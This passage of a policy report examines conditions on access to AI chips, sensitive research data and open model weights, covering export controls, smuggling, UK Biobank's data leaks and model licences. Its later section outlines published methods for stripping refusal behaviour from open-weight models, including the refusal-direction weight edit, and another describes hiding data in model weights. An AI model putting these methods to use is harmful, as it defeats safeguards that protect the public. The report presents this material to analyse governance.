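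Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The government cites a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, and the government may impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

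Finally, the rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The effects appeared within days. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. One seller told a chip marketplace that it was selling because of the rule. Data centres in Asia began offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects.

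Few other access conditions have changed behaviour so visibly or so quickly. A week before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had already tried its own condition, a 51% non-Chinese quota for its cloud partners. If the quota applies to capacity, a data centre with 20,000 H100s could still have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, about 13 times as many as the rule now allows without a licence.

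### How many chips get through

All estimates of chip diversion depend on indirect evidence because smugglers don't publish their sales. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used reported cases and other signs of the trade to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and other evidence, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months.

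The newest and highest estimate, from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is about 1.1 million chips if they are all H100s and each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, or 750,000 if they are all B300s at about 2 kilowatts each.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data but also present some public trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of this gap could arise without smuggling, because China records where the goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. Many such servers contain ordinary processors that anyone may sell.

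The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine with eight advanced AI chips and far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. But nobody can tell from the price which chip a server contains. Nanos and colleagues also work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells its more detailed data to subscribers. The estimates cover different periods and routes, so the difference between 140,000 and a million chips doesn't show that smuggling has grown sevenfold.

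Prosecutors have also brought larger cases. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that some of those involved had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If true, this is a serious problem for any condition that relies on someone visiting a data centre to count machines.

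US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing chips to China. Johnson reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

BIS has few people to check on all this. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. In 2023 it carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks across all kinds of controlled products. A visit to a data centre also shows only which machines are there that day.

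The earlier model shows roughly how often BIS would have to catch smugglers to deter them. Suppose a trader makes a profit of 30% of a shipment's value and faces a fine of twice its value. Smuggling stops paying when the chance of a penalty reaches 0.3 ÷ 2 = 15%. The threat of prison lowers that figure, but a trader can ignore the fine if American courts can't reach him or his company has no assets. Stan reported that B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen in late November, and that one vendor there said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

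The controls seem to make chips harder to get. Downing reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. A high price means Chinese buyers are competing for a limited supply, although those with enough money can still buy chips.

### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could avoid many visits if chips could prove their location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

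Someone cheating can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The location check therefore depends mainly on keeping the secret key inside the chip, and on what happens when a chip stops responding, since it may have been smuggled or just switched off.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 and still a bill in early 2026, would require exported advanced chips to have location verification and exporters to tell BIS about signs of diversion. Nvidia opposes any mechanism for disabling chips remotely because it believes hackers could exploit it. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Installing the software is optional, so smugglers would not do it. China's internet regulator summoned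 Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market.

Location verification would help against chip smuggling but not against remote rental, because a chip that is legally in Malaysia reports the same location whoever is using it.

### What the conditions are for

Nearly all of these conditions either concern who gets the chips and how recipients protect them, or serve American economic interests. The table sorts the main ones.

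| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Control who uses the chips | Headquarters tests, lists of remote users, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, bans on military use |
| Prevent theft and diversion | Physical security, staff checks, audits, storage standards for weights |
| Favour American customers and investment | The 50% limit on sales to China, supply certifications, the UAE's matching investments |
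| Check the hardware | Laboratory tests of chips, shipment reports |
| Make developers test or control their models | None |

Some entries do bear on AI safety. Securing model weights matters because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. The China rule bans using the chips for biological or chemical weapons, but a developer with no such purpose could comply without ever checking whether its model would help someone else build such a weapon. Limiting Chinese companies' compute might also give American developers more time to be careful, although they could just as well use their lead to go faster.

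BIS usually keeps individual licences confidential, so the operator of a particular Gulf data centre may have accepted terms about the models trained there that appear in neither the published rules nor the announcements.

BIS already requires exporters to get a certificate from an independent laboratory, and it could require another showing that the buyer had let an outside evaluator test its largest models. The exporter would then depend on a customer's conduct long after the sale, and a Chinese developer would have to open its models to an evaluator that Washington trusted. This looks more feasible in the Gulf, since recipients there already accept audits and want more chips. Anthropic's June 2026 commitments show that the government can use export controls to obtain promises about models, though in that case it had restricted the models themselves.

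Even a licence with strict safety terms would not cover most frontier AI development. A developer that trains its models on chips that stay in the United States doesn't need an export licence, and the November rule exempts American companies from the new licence requirement in the five added countries.

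## Research enclaves, biobank committees and restricted training data

Statistical agencies and medical researchers have attached conditions to sensitive data for decades, so the record of what recipients do afterwards is longer than for chips or cloud computing. They share such data in two main ways. In the first, researchers work with the data in a secure enclave and take away only their results. In the second, a data access committee decides who may have the data, the researcher's institution signs a contract, and the researcher downloads a copy.

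### A statistical agency's enclave

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lets researchers analyse tax, census and survey records in an enclave called the Secure Research Service. It decides on access using the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of its work in the early 2000s. Under this framework, the ONS considers whether the people, project, setting, data and outputs are each safe enough. Strictness about one can make up for a weakness in another. Because an enclave's operators control the computers and check what leaves, for instance, they can let researchers see quite detailed records.

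Suppose an economist wants to find out whether people with long commutes take more sick leave.

To be accredited, a researcher shows that she has a degree with enough statistics, or equivalent experience. She takes a course on confidentiality and the law, passes a test and signs a declaration.

*Project approval.* A panel considers whether the project is lawful, ethical and likely to benefit the public.

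The researcher logs in to a desktop that has no internet connection, and she can't copy files out of it. ONS staff have already removed names and addresses from the records, and the system logs what she does.

When a researcher wants to take a table out of the enclave, trained staff check it first. British enclaves commonly require every figure to be based on at least ten people. If one cell covers three air traffic controllers in a small town, the checker sends the table back. Deleting that cell may not be enough, because a reader could recover it by subtracting the other cells from the total. Checkers also have to compare new outputs with old ones. If one table gives the average pay of 20 employees as £40,000 and a later one gives the average for 19 of them as £38,000, a reader can work out that the missing employee earns 20 × 40,000 − 19 × 38,000 = £78,000.

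An economist who unlawfully disclosed personal records could go to prison for up to two years. The output check works even if she doesn't fear that penalty, because it stops the file before it leaves the enclave, whereas most of the other conditions discussed so far rely on catching a breach afterwards. She could still photograph her screen, but she couldn't copy half a million records that way.

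### From an application to a download

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which links people's genetic data to their traits and illnesses. An applicant describes the proposed research and agrees to a code of conduct, and the applicant's institution must also sign the request. A data access committee compares the proposal with the limits on each dataset. If participants agreed only to research on diabetes, for instance, the committee should refuse a study of intelligence. The applicant and the institution also accept a Data Use Certification Agreement, to which NIH adds each dataset's particular limits. The researcher can then download the files.

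UK Biobank, a charity, holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. A committee of its board investigated a breach in 2026, and its report, UK Biobank (2026), describes the application process. An institution must have a record of genuine health research and be in a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The project must be health research in the public interest, and the researchers must publish their findings and return their results for others to use. The institution then signs a non-negotiable Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to pass them on, and to delete them when the project ends, usually after three years.

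UK Biobank also uses the Five Safes, but until 2024 it applied them to data that most researchers kept on their own computers.

| | ONS enclave | UK Biobank's downloads, 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Individuals who have passed a test | Researchers and institutions that staff have vetted |
| Safe projects | A panel looks for public benefit | Health research in the public interest |
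| Safe settings | The agency's own computers | The researcher's computers, under a contract |
| Safe data | Direct identifiers removed | Direct identifiers removed |
| Safe outputs | Staff check files before they leave | Staff review publications |

Reviewing publications is a late check, because any data in them is already public.

### What NIH learn after they approve a project

Few policy violations have been reported at dbGaP. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gives an early count of 27 violations for nearly 21,000 approved requests, or about 0.13%. By July 2018 the total had reached 38, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). Some of these were mistakes by the institutions that supplied the data. In one case, a dataset included a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and NIH confirmed that the 49 users who had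 downloaded it destroyed their copies and the analyses based on them.

Researchers have broken the terms too. In 2009 a Yale group retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because it had published before an embargo on the data ended. The violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024 included research outside the approved request, data use by people without approval, and compromised servers.

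Nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed. *Human Genomic Data*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that NIH learned of the confirmed violations from progress reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. NIH had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively. If NIH heard about only one violation in 20, the 27 early reports would imply 540 violations, or 2.6% of approved requests. That would still be a small share, but a single request can cover thousands of people's genomes.

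Other committees seem to have similar difficulties. Mahsa Shabani and colleagues interviewed 20 committee members and other experts for a study published in 2016, and were told that committees had limited means of monitoring users after approval. UK Biobank requires more than many, in that each institution must file an annual report stating that it complies with the agreement. Staff also compare publications with the approved project and check whether the listed authors had permission to use the data. These checks can reveal that a researcher published on an unapproved subject, but not that they gave a copy of the data to an unauthorised person.

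### UK Biobank's leaks

UK Biobank first found participants' data on a public website in 2022. Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded data files along with it, mostly to GitHub, a code-sharing site. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, by Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley, draws on a Guardian investigation to count at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, posted by Cynddl, later counted 110 notices, which targeted 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers.

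UK Biobank and its critics disagree about how much harm this did. The files had no names or addresses. Replying to the Guardian, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will (Collins 2026). The newspaper had identified one participant, but from two facts she had volunteered. Rocher and Morley answer that individual records in such datasets are often unique, so someone who knows a few things about a person may be able to find that person's record. The Guardian's test supports their claim that this is possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone would try.

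UK Biobank responded with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and daily automated searches. It also suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless.

The breach of April 2026 was deliberate. On April 14 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data through them.

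In 2024 UK Biobank had moved nearly all new work to its own cloud platform and marked the original files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data and exported them as if they were results. At two of the hospitals involved, the lead researchers said that someone who was not on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

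UK Biobank had been warned that data could be taken from its platform. In April 2025 medConfidential (2025), a British campaign group, quoted a letter in which users of the platform said that a "nefarious user could trivially export data". UK Biobank was already planning an automatic check but kept the platform open in the meantime.

The investigation also shows how hard it is to assign blame from a distance. UK Biobank could trace data to a project by comparing them with its own records, but otherwise it relied on the institutions' own accounts. It banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and a partner hospital after matching a screenshot in one listing to their project. The dataset that the Beijing hospital obtained from the seller turned out to come from a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank said it might revisit the ban once it finished investigating. If the Beijing hospital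 had nothing to do with the sale, the ban was a wrongful penalty, which in the earlier model is a reason for honest recipients to stay away.

### Getting copies back

About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data under the old system. As of June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Many may have deleted the data and forgotten to say so. Institutions must still delete the data after their agreements end, but UK Biobank can't remove downloaded copies by closing an account.

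UK Biobank can use access to its platform, which many of these institutions want, to enforce promises to delete copies it doesn't control. After the breach it closed the platform to everyone, and Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and data deletion would regain access. This should work on an active university with several projects, but much less well on one that has finished with the data. An institution could also confirm deletion without having deleted every copy. The agreement allows UK Biobank to audit deletion, and the committee recommended that it do so where the risk is greatest, but an auditor can't prove that no copy remains on somebody's laptop.

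### Download and enclave compared

The evidence favours enclaves that check outputs. Researchers with their own copy of a data file can easily leave it in a public code folder, which is nearly impossible if they never had a copy. UK Biobank's committee reasonably expects the GitHub problem to disappear as the old copies do. But the 2026 breach happened on a platform that looked like an enclave and lacked the output check, so moving the work to the gatekeeper's computers isn't enough.

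Some enclaves never show researchers the real records. In OpenSAFELY, which covers the general practice records of most people in England, researchers write their code using made-up data. The system then runs the code on the real records and publishes a log of what it ran. A borrowed password would be much less useful there, but exploratory work is harder.

Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their output files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 each, they would cost £4 million a year. UK Biobank is therefore buying an automatic system that uses AI to decide which files may leave the platform, and expects to finish it in 2027. The system will block some safe files and release some unsafe ones. The committee's statement that such a breach "should no longer be possible" afterwards seems too confident, because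 a patient thief could spread records over many small files.

The closure delayed research. On April 23 UK Biobank stopped all running analyses and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. It later planned a phased return from September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on November 13, 204 days after the closure, that an outside security company had approved the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's notice *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a staged reopening and invites users to a briefing on December 16. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and delays to funded projects. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months, but the next release of new data won't come until the first half of 2027, according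 to its page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

Almost all of the researchers UK Biobank suspended had done nothing wrong. A gatekeeper that checks outputs from the start can suspend one user, but UK Biobank had to suspend everyone because it couldn't otherwise stop the next export. The disruption to researchers has to be weighed against the risk of losing participants' trust. By May 22, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact, about 0.04%, had confirmed their withdrawal. Rocher and Morley point to a worse precedent in England, where 1.5 million patients opted out of sharing their records before the government abandoned a central database in 2016.

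Downloads can involve long delays too. WashU's *Implementation Update for Data Management and Access Practices* (2024) says that, from January 25, 2025, NIH requires users to attest that their own computer systems meet a US government security standard. COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH refused universities' request for more time but let institutions deviate from some of the requirements. In October 2025, Wake Forest University's medical research institute paused all access to dbGaP while it worked on 110 security controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). The download model can therefore end up requiring every university to build something like its own enclave.

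Approval often takes longer than any later stage. A British team studying children with congenital heart disease reported in 2021 that it had taken about two and a half years to obtain linked national records. An enclave doesn't shorten the approval process, and may add a wait for output checks at the end.

NIH has also excluded some applicants altogether. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela lost access to controlled data on April 4, 2025. The ban removes some risks and is easy to enforce when someone applies, but it shuts out every honest researcher in those countries, whatever terms they would accept.

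### When the output is a model

A person can read through a table of averages but not a model's weights, which may preserve details of the people in the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could get GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including names and telephone numbers. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. Releasing such a model from an enclave could therefore release participants' data as well.

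British researchers began to work out how to check models in a project called GRAIMATTER, which published recommendations in 2022, and later built software called SACRO-ML for the purpose. A check goes roughly like this:

1. *The type of model.* Some models contain training records by design. A "nearest neighbour" model, for example, makes a prediction about a new patient by looking up the most similar patients it has stored, so exporting it means exporting them.
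2. *The settings.* A decision tree sorts people into groups by asking a series of questions. If the researcher let it continue until some groups contained one person, it has the same fault as a table with a cell of one.
3. *Simulated attacks.* The checker attacks the model to see what an outsider could learn from it.

The standard attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, if everyone in the dataset has HIV, say. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. In a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, the attacker trains many similar models, some with the person's record and some without, and compares how confident they are about that record. If q is the probability that a model gives to the right answer for the record, the attacker converts it into a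 score,

s = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)),

and calculates how much more likely the score is if the record was in the training data:

Λ = p(s | in) ÷ p(s | out).

Suppose the model under test gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, so that s is about 4.6. Suppose also that s averages 4.5 for models trained with the record and 1.5 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Λ is about 120. An attacker who had put the chance that the person was in the dataset at 1% should now put it at about 55%. A checker who sees many results like this would refuse to release the model.

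Researchers can limit the leak by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record changes the result much. In its strictest form, it guarantees that Λ can't exceed e^ε, where ε is a number the researcher chooses. With ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7, and the same attacker's suspicion could rise only from 1% to about 2.7%. But the noise makes the model less accurate, and this tends to be worst for people with rare conditions, who are often the reason for using such a large dataset.

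A model that passes the simulated attacks has resisted only the attacks that the checker tried. The tests also assume an honest researcher. Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2017 that someone can deliberately hide data in a model, for instance in the last digits of its weights, with little effect on how well it works. A thief who uses eight bits of each weight in a model with 100 million weights can hide 100 megabytes, or 200 bytes on every UK Biobank participant, which is enough for a short medical history. Rounding the weights before release would destroy data hidden in their last digits, but data can be hidden in other ways.

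NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) takes a simpler approach and bars users from sharing generative AI models, or their parameters, trained on human genomic data from the controlled repositories. Nobody has to decide whether a particular model leaks data. But the rule also blocks the sharing of harmless models, and NIH still relies on users to say what they trained on. A compromise is to keep the model in the enclave and let outsiders query it. The gatekeeper can then limit the number of queries or turn the model off, although someone who sends enough queries may still be able to carry out a membership attack.

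### Data that could make a model dangerous

The controls above protect the people the data describe. Since 2025 some researchers have proposed restricting certain biological data because a model trained on them might help someone make a dangerous virus. Checking outputs for privacy would not address this risk, because a model could learn which changes make viruses spread more easily without remembering any single record.

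The most detailed proposal is *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues published in Science in February 2026. It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The great majority of biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. Each higher level would cover data more useful for predicting or designing the harmful properties of viruses, and the highest would include experimental results on changes that make human viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Controls would tighten with each level, from registering users at the lower restricted levels to vetting them and keeping the data in secure computing environments at the upper ones. The proposal mainly covers new data, because restricting files that thousands of laboratories already have would achieve little.

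Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for its genome model Evo 2, and the model handled such viruses poorly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on dangerous biology out of the training text of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far more than models that had learned the material and then been trained to refuse.

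Anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it. James Black and colleagues further trained a version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen, and was slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help the Covid virus evade immunity. Because the training sequences were public, this result supports the case for restricting rarer and more informative experimental data, but weakens the case for restricting ordinary genome sequences.

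In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues designed complete virus genomes with Evo models, after training them further on a family of viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, but the team needed only thousands of related genomes for the extra training, so a fairly small collection of the right data can matter a great deal.

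The levels face serious objections. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories need much the same data as an attacker would, and need it quickly during an outbreak. Scientists in poorer countries might find it harder to pass the vetting, even when the samples came from their own patients. A laboratory in a country that ignored the scheme could publish the data anyway. Someone also has to assign new experiments to levels before anyone knows what future models could learn from them. Supporters can reply that only a narrow set of data would need strict controls, and that an attacker could not easily replace it because collecting it is slow and expensive.

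The levels appear to remain a proposal, and no large public repository seems to have adopted them. Some developers, such as the Arc Institute, have left dangerous data out of their own training, but they did so by choice and not as a condition imposed by anyone else. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance published in July, sets expectations for giving approved users access to human genomes. It focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), and therefore on protecting the data.

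### How far the terms reach

The data terms described here govern the data, the people and computers that handle it, and sometimes the models trained on it. None of them requires a developer to behave safely in general. An AI company that used dbGaP, for example, would have to secure the systems holding the genomes and could not share any generative model trained on them, but it could release an untested chatbot trained on other data without breaking the terms.

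The sanctions are broader than the terms. UK Biobank banned whole hospitals over what one person did, and it is ending all their approved projects. This gives universities a reason to supervise every researcher who uses the data. A committee could in principle use the same threat to secure a broader commitment, by refusing data to any company that didn't submit its biological models to outside testing. The biosecurity levels would be a natural place to try this, because their purpose is to limit what models can do. The threat would be weak against a company training general language models, since it gets most of its text from the open web.

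### Robots.txt

A website owner can ask that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Each crawler's operator chooses whether to comply. The technical standard for robots.txt states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation, and in December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

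More and more website owners have restricted the use of their text as AI training data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that within about a year, restrictions had come to cover 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of training data, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. Researchers at Duke University studied crawlers' visits to a group of websites in 2025 and found that crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely read the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that the share of AI crawler visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about crawling, but the direction of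 its figures is consistent with the Duke study. By the same figures, AI crawlers still respected the file on most visits, even though it can't block them and ignoring it carries hardly any penalty, perhaps because large AI companies care about their reputations and want to avoid lawsuits.

Some website owners have since begun to block AI crawlers instead of only asking them to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. A month later it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to get past such blocks. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken visits made on behalf of users for crawling and had attributed some traffic to Perplexity that wasn't its own.

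## Licences and gated downloads for model weights

A company can't recall model weights once it has published them, but it can release them under a licence that sets terms for their use. Some companies also gate the download, requiring people to identify themselves and accept the licence first.

### What a recipient accepts

Suppose a small software company wants to build a customer-service assistant on Llama 4, a family of language models that Meta released in April 2025. An employee goes to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the process is roughly this:

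1. *Form.* She signs in, chooses a model and fills in her details. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a publisher that gates a model receives each applicant's username and email address and can ask for more. Access goes to her personally, not to her employer.
2. *Licence.* She accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). By its own wording, the agreement also binds anyone who uses or distributes Llama without clicking "I Accept".
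3. *Approval.* The publisher can have its staff decide on each request. A reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* explains that Meta's employees do this for Llama, and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene. As the title suggests, the same person can succeed on one site and fail on the other.
4. *Use.* The company must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which the licence incorporates.
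5. *Passing it on.* If the company distributes Llama or a product that contains it, it must include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". If it publishes a model that it trained with Llama's help, the model's name must begin with "Llama".

These checks are light compared with UK Biobank's, since no committee has to approve a project.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans many uses, including military use, malware and operating critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid. The policy also forbids users to "remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Almost all of these terms are use restrictions. The closest to a conduct condition is a duty to tell end users about known dangers of the system, which a company can avoid by not looking for dangers.

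### Llama, RAIL and Kimi K3

Well-known models released under Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) in 2022 include the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The licences allow commercial use but list forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the model on must include those bans "as an enforceable provision" in their agreement with the next user. Under Stable Diffusion's version, OpenRAIL-M, the licensor also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but has no way to do so once someone has downloaded the model.

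Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a very different licence. It lets people "deal in the Software without restriction", subject to a few mostly commercial conditions.

| | Llama 4 | OpenRAIL-M | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A long list, including military use | A list, including medical advice | None listed, but users must obey the law |
| Duty to later users | Include the licence | Bind them to the same bans | Include the copyright and permission notice |
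| Limits on large firms | Separate licence if a firm had over 700 million monthly users at Llama 4's release | None | Separate agreement for firms that host models and have over $20 million in annual revenue |
| Branding | "Built with Llama" | None | "Kimi K3" on very large commercial products |

Moonshot's commercial terms are stricter for K3 than for its 2025 model K2, whose licence added only the branding rule to a standard permissive licence (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Interconnected calls K3's $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

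That clause could matter for safety. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting firm, which Moonshot can identify and negotiate with. Moonshot could require these firms to screen their customers or watch for cyberattacks, but neither requirement is in the public licence.

Most publishers impose no use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% had an explicit licence but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Some publishers also issue conflicting terms. Alibaba releases most of its popular Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and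 change them. Its separate usage policy restricts some uses, but the models' pages don't refer to it.

### The leak of the first Llama

When Meta announced its first Llama model on February 24, 2023, it offered the weights for non-commercial research and considered applications one by one, mainly from researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download the weights.

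Meta sent takedown notices but couldn't retrieve the copied weights. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and continued to give approved researchers access. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use by almost anyone.

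A gate of this kind fails if a single recipient leaks the file. If each of n recipients independently leaks it with probability q, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Better screening would lower q, but a publisher that wants thousands of researchers to use its model would need almost all of them to be both honest and careful with their passwords.

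### Why breaches are hard to detect and punish

Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta can't see their prompts or the model's outputs unless they share them. Meta therefore depends largely on other people to notice violations of its terms, and it has an email address for reporting them.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for military dialogue and question answering. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. The breach became known because the researchers described the tool in a published paper. They had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Reuters did not establish how capable the tool was or whether the army had used it.

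A few days later, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta still considers requests for otherwise prohibited uses case by case. An American contractor has a reason to ask, because it can be sued and needs Meta's goodwill, but a Chinese military institute has little to gain from asking, since it already has a copy and can use it without Meta's help.

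A model trained to refuse dangerous requests offers some protection even when nobody is watching, but its users can undo that training. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues further trained Llama 2's chat models until the largest refused only about 1% of harmful requests on their tests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a method that needs no further training:

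1. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers.
2. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This gave a direction r, scaled to length 1, that was closely linked to refusal.
3. They changed each weight matrix W that adds to this activity, to W′ = W − r rᵀ W, so that it could no longer push the activity in that direction.

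"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes an edit to model weights that largely stopped refusals in the 13 open chat models tested, with little effect on their other abilities. Meta's policy forbids such edits, but anyone with the weights can make them in private.

The sanctions are also weak. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then "delete and cease use" of the model. A user who ignores this still has the file, so Meta would have to sue to enforce the requirement. If Meta detected and proved one breach in 1,000 and won $1 million each time, the expected penalty per breach (pF in the earlier model) would be $1,000.

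### Does copyright protect weights?

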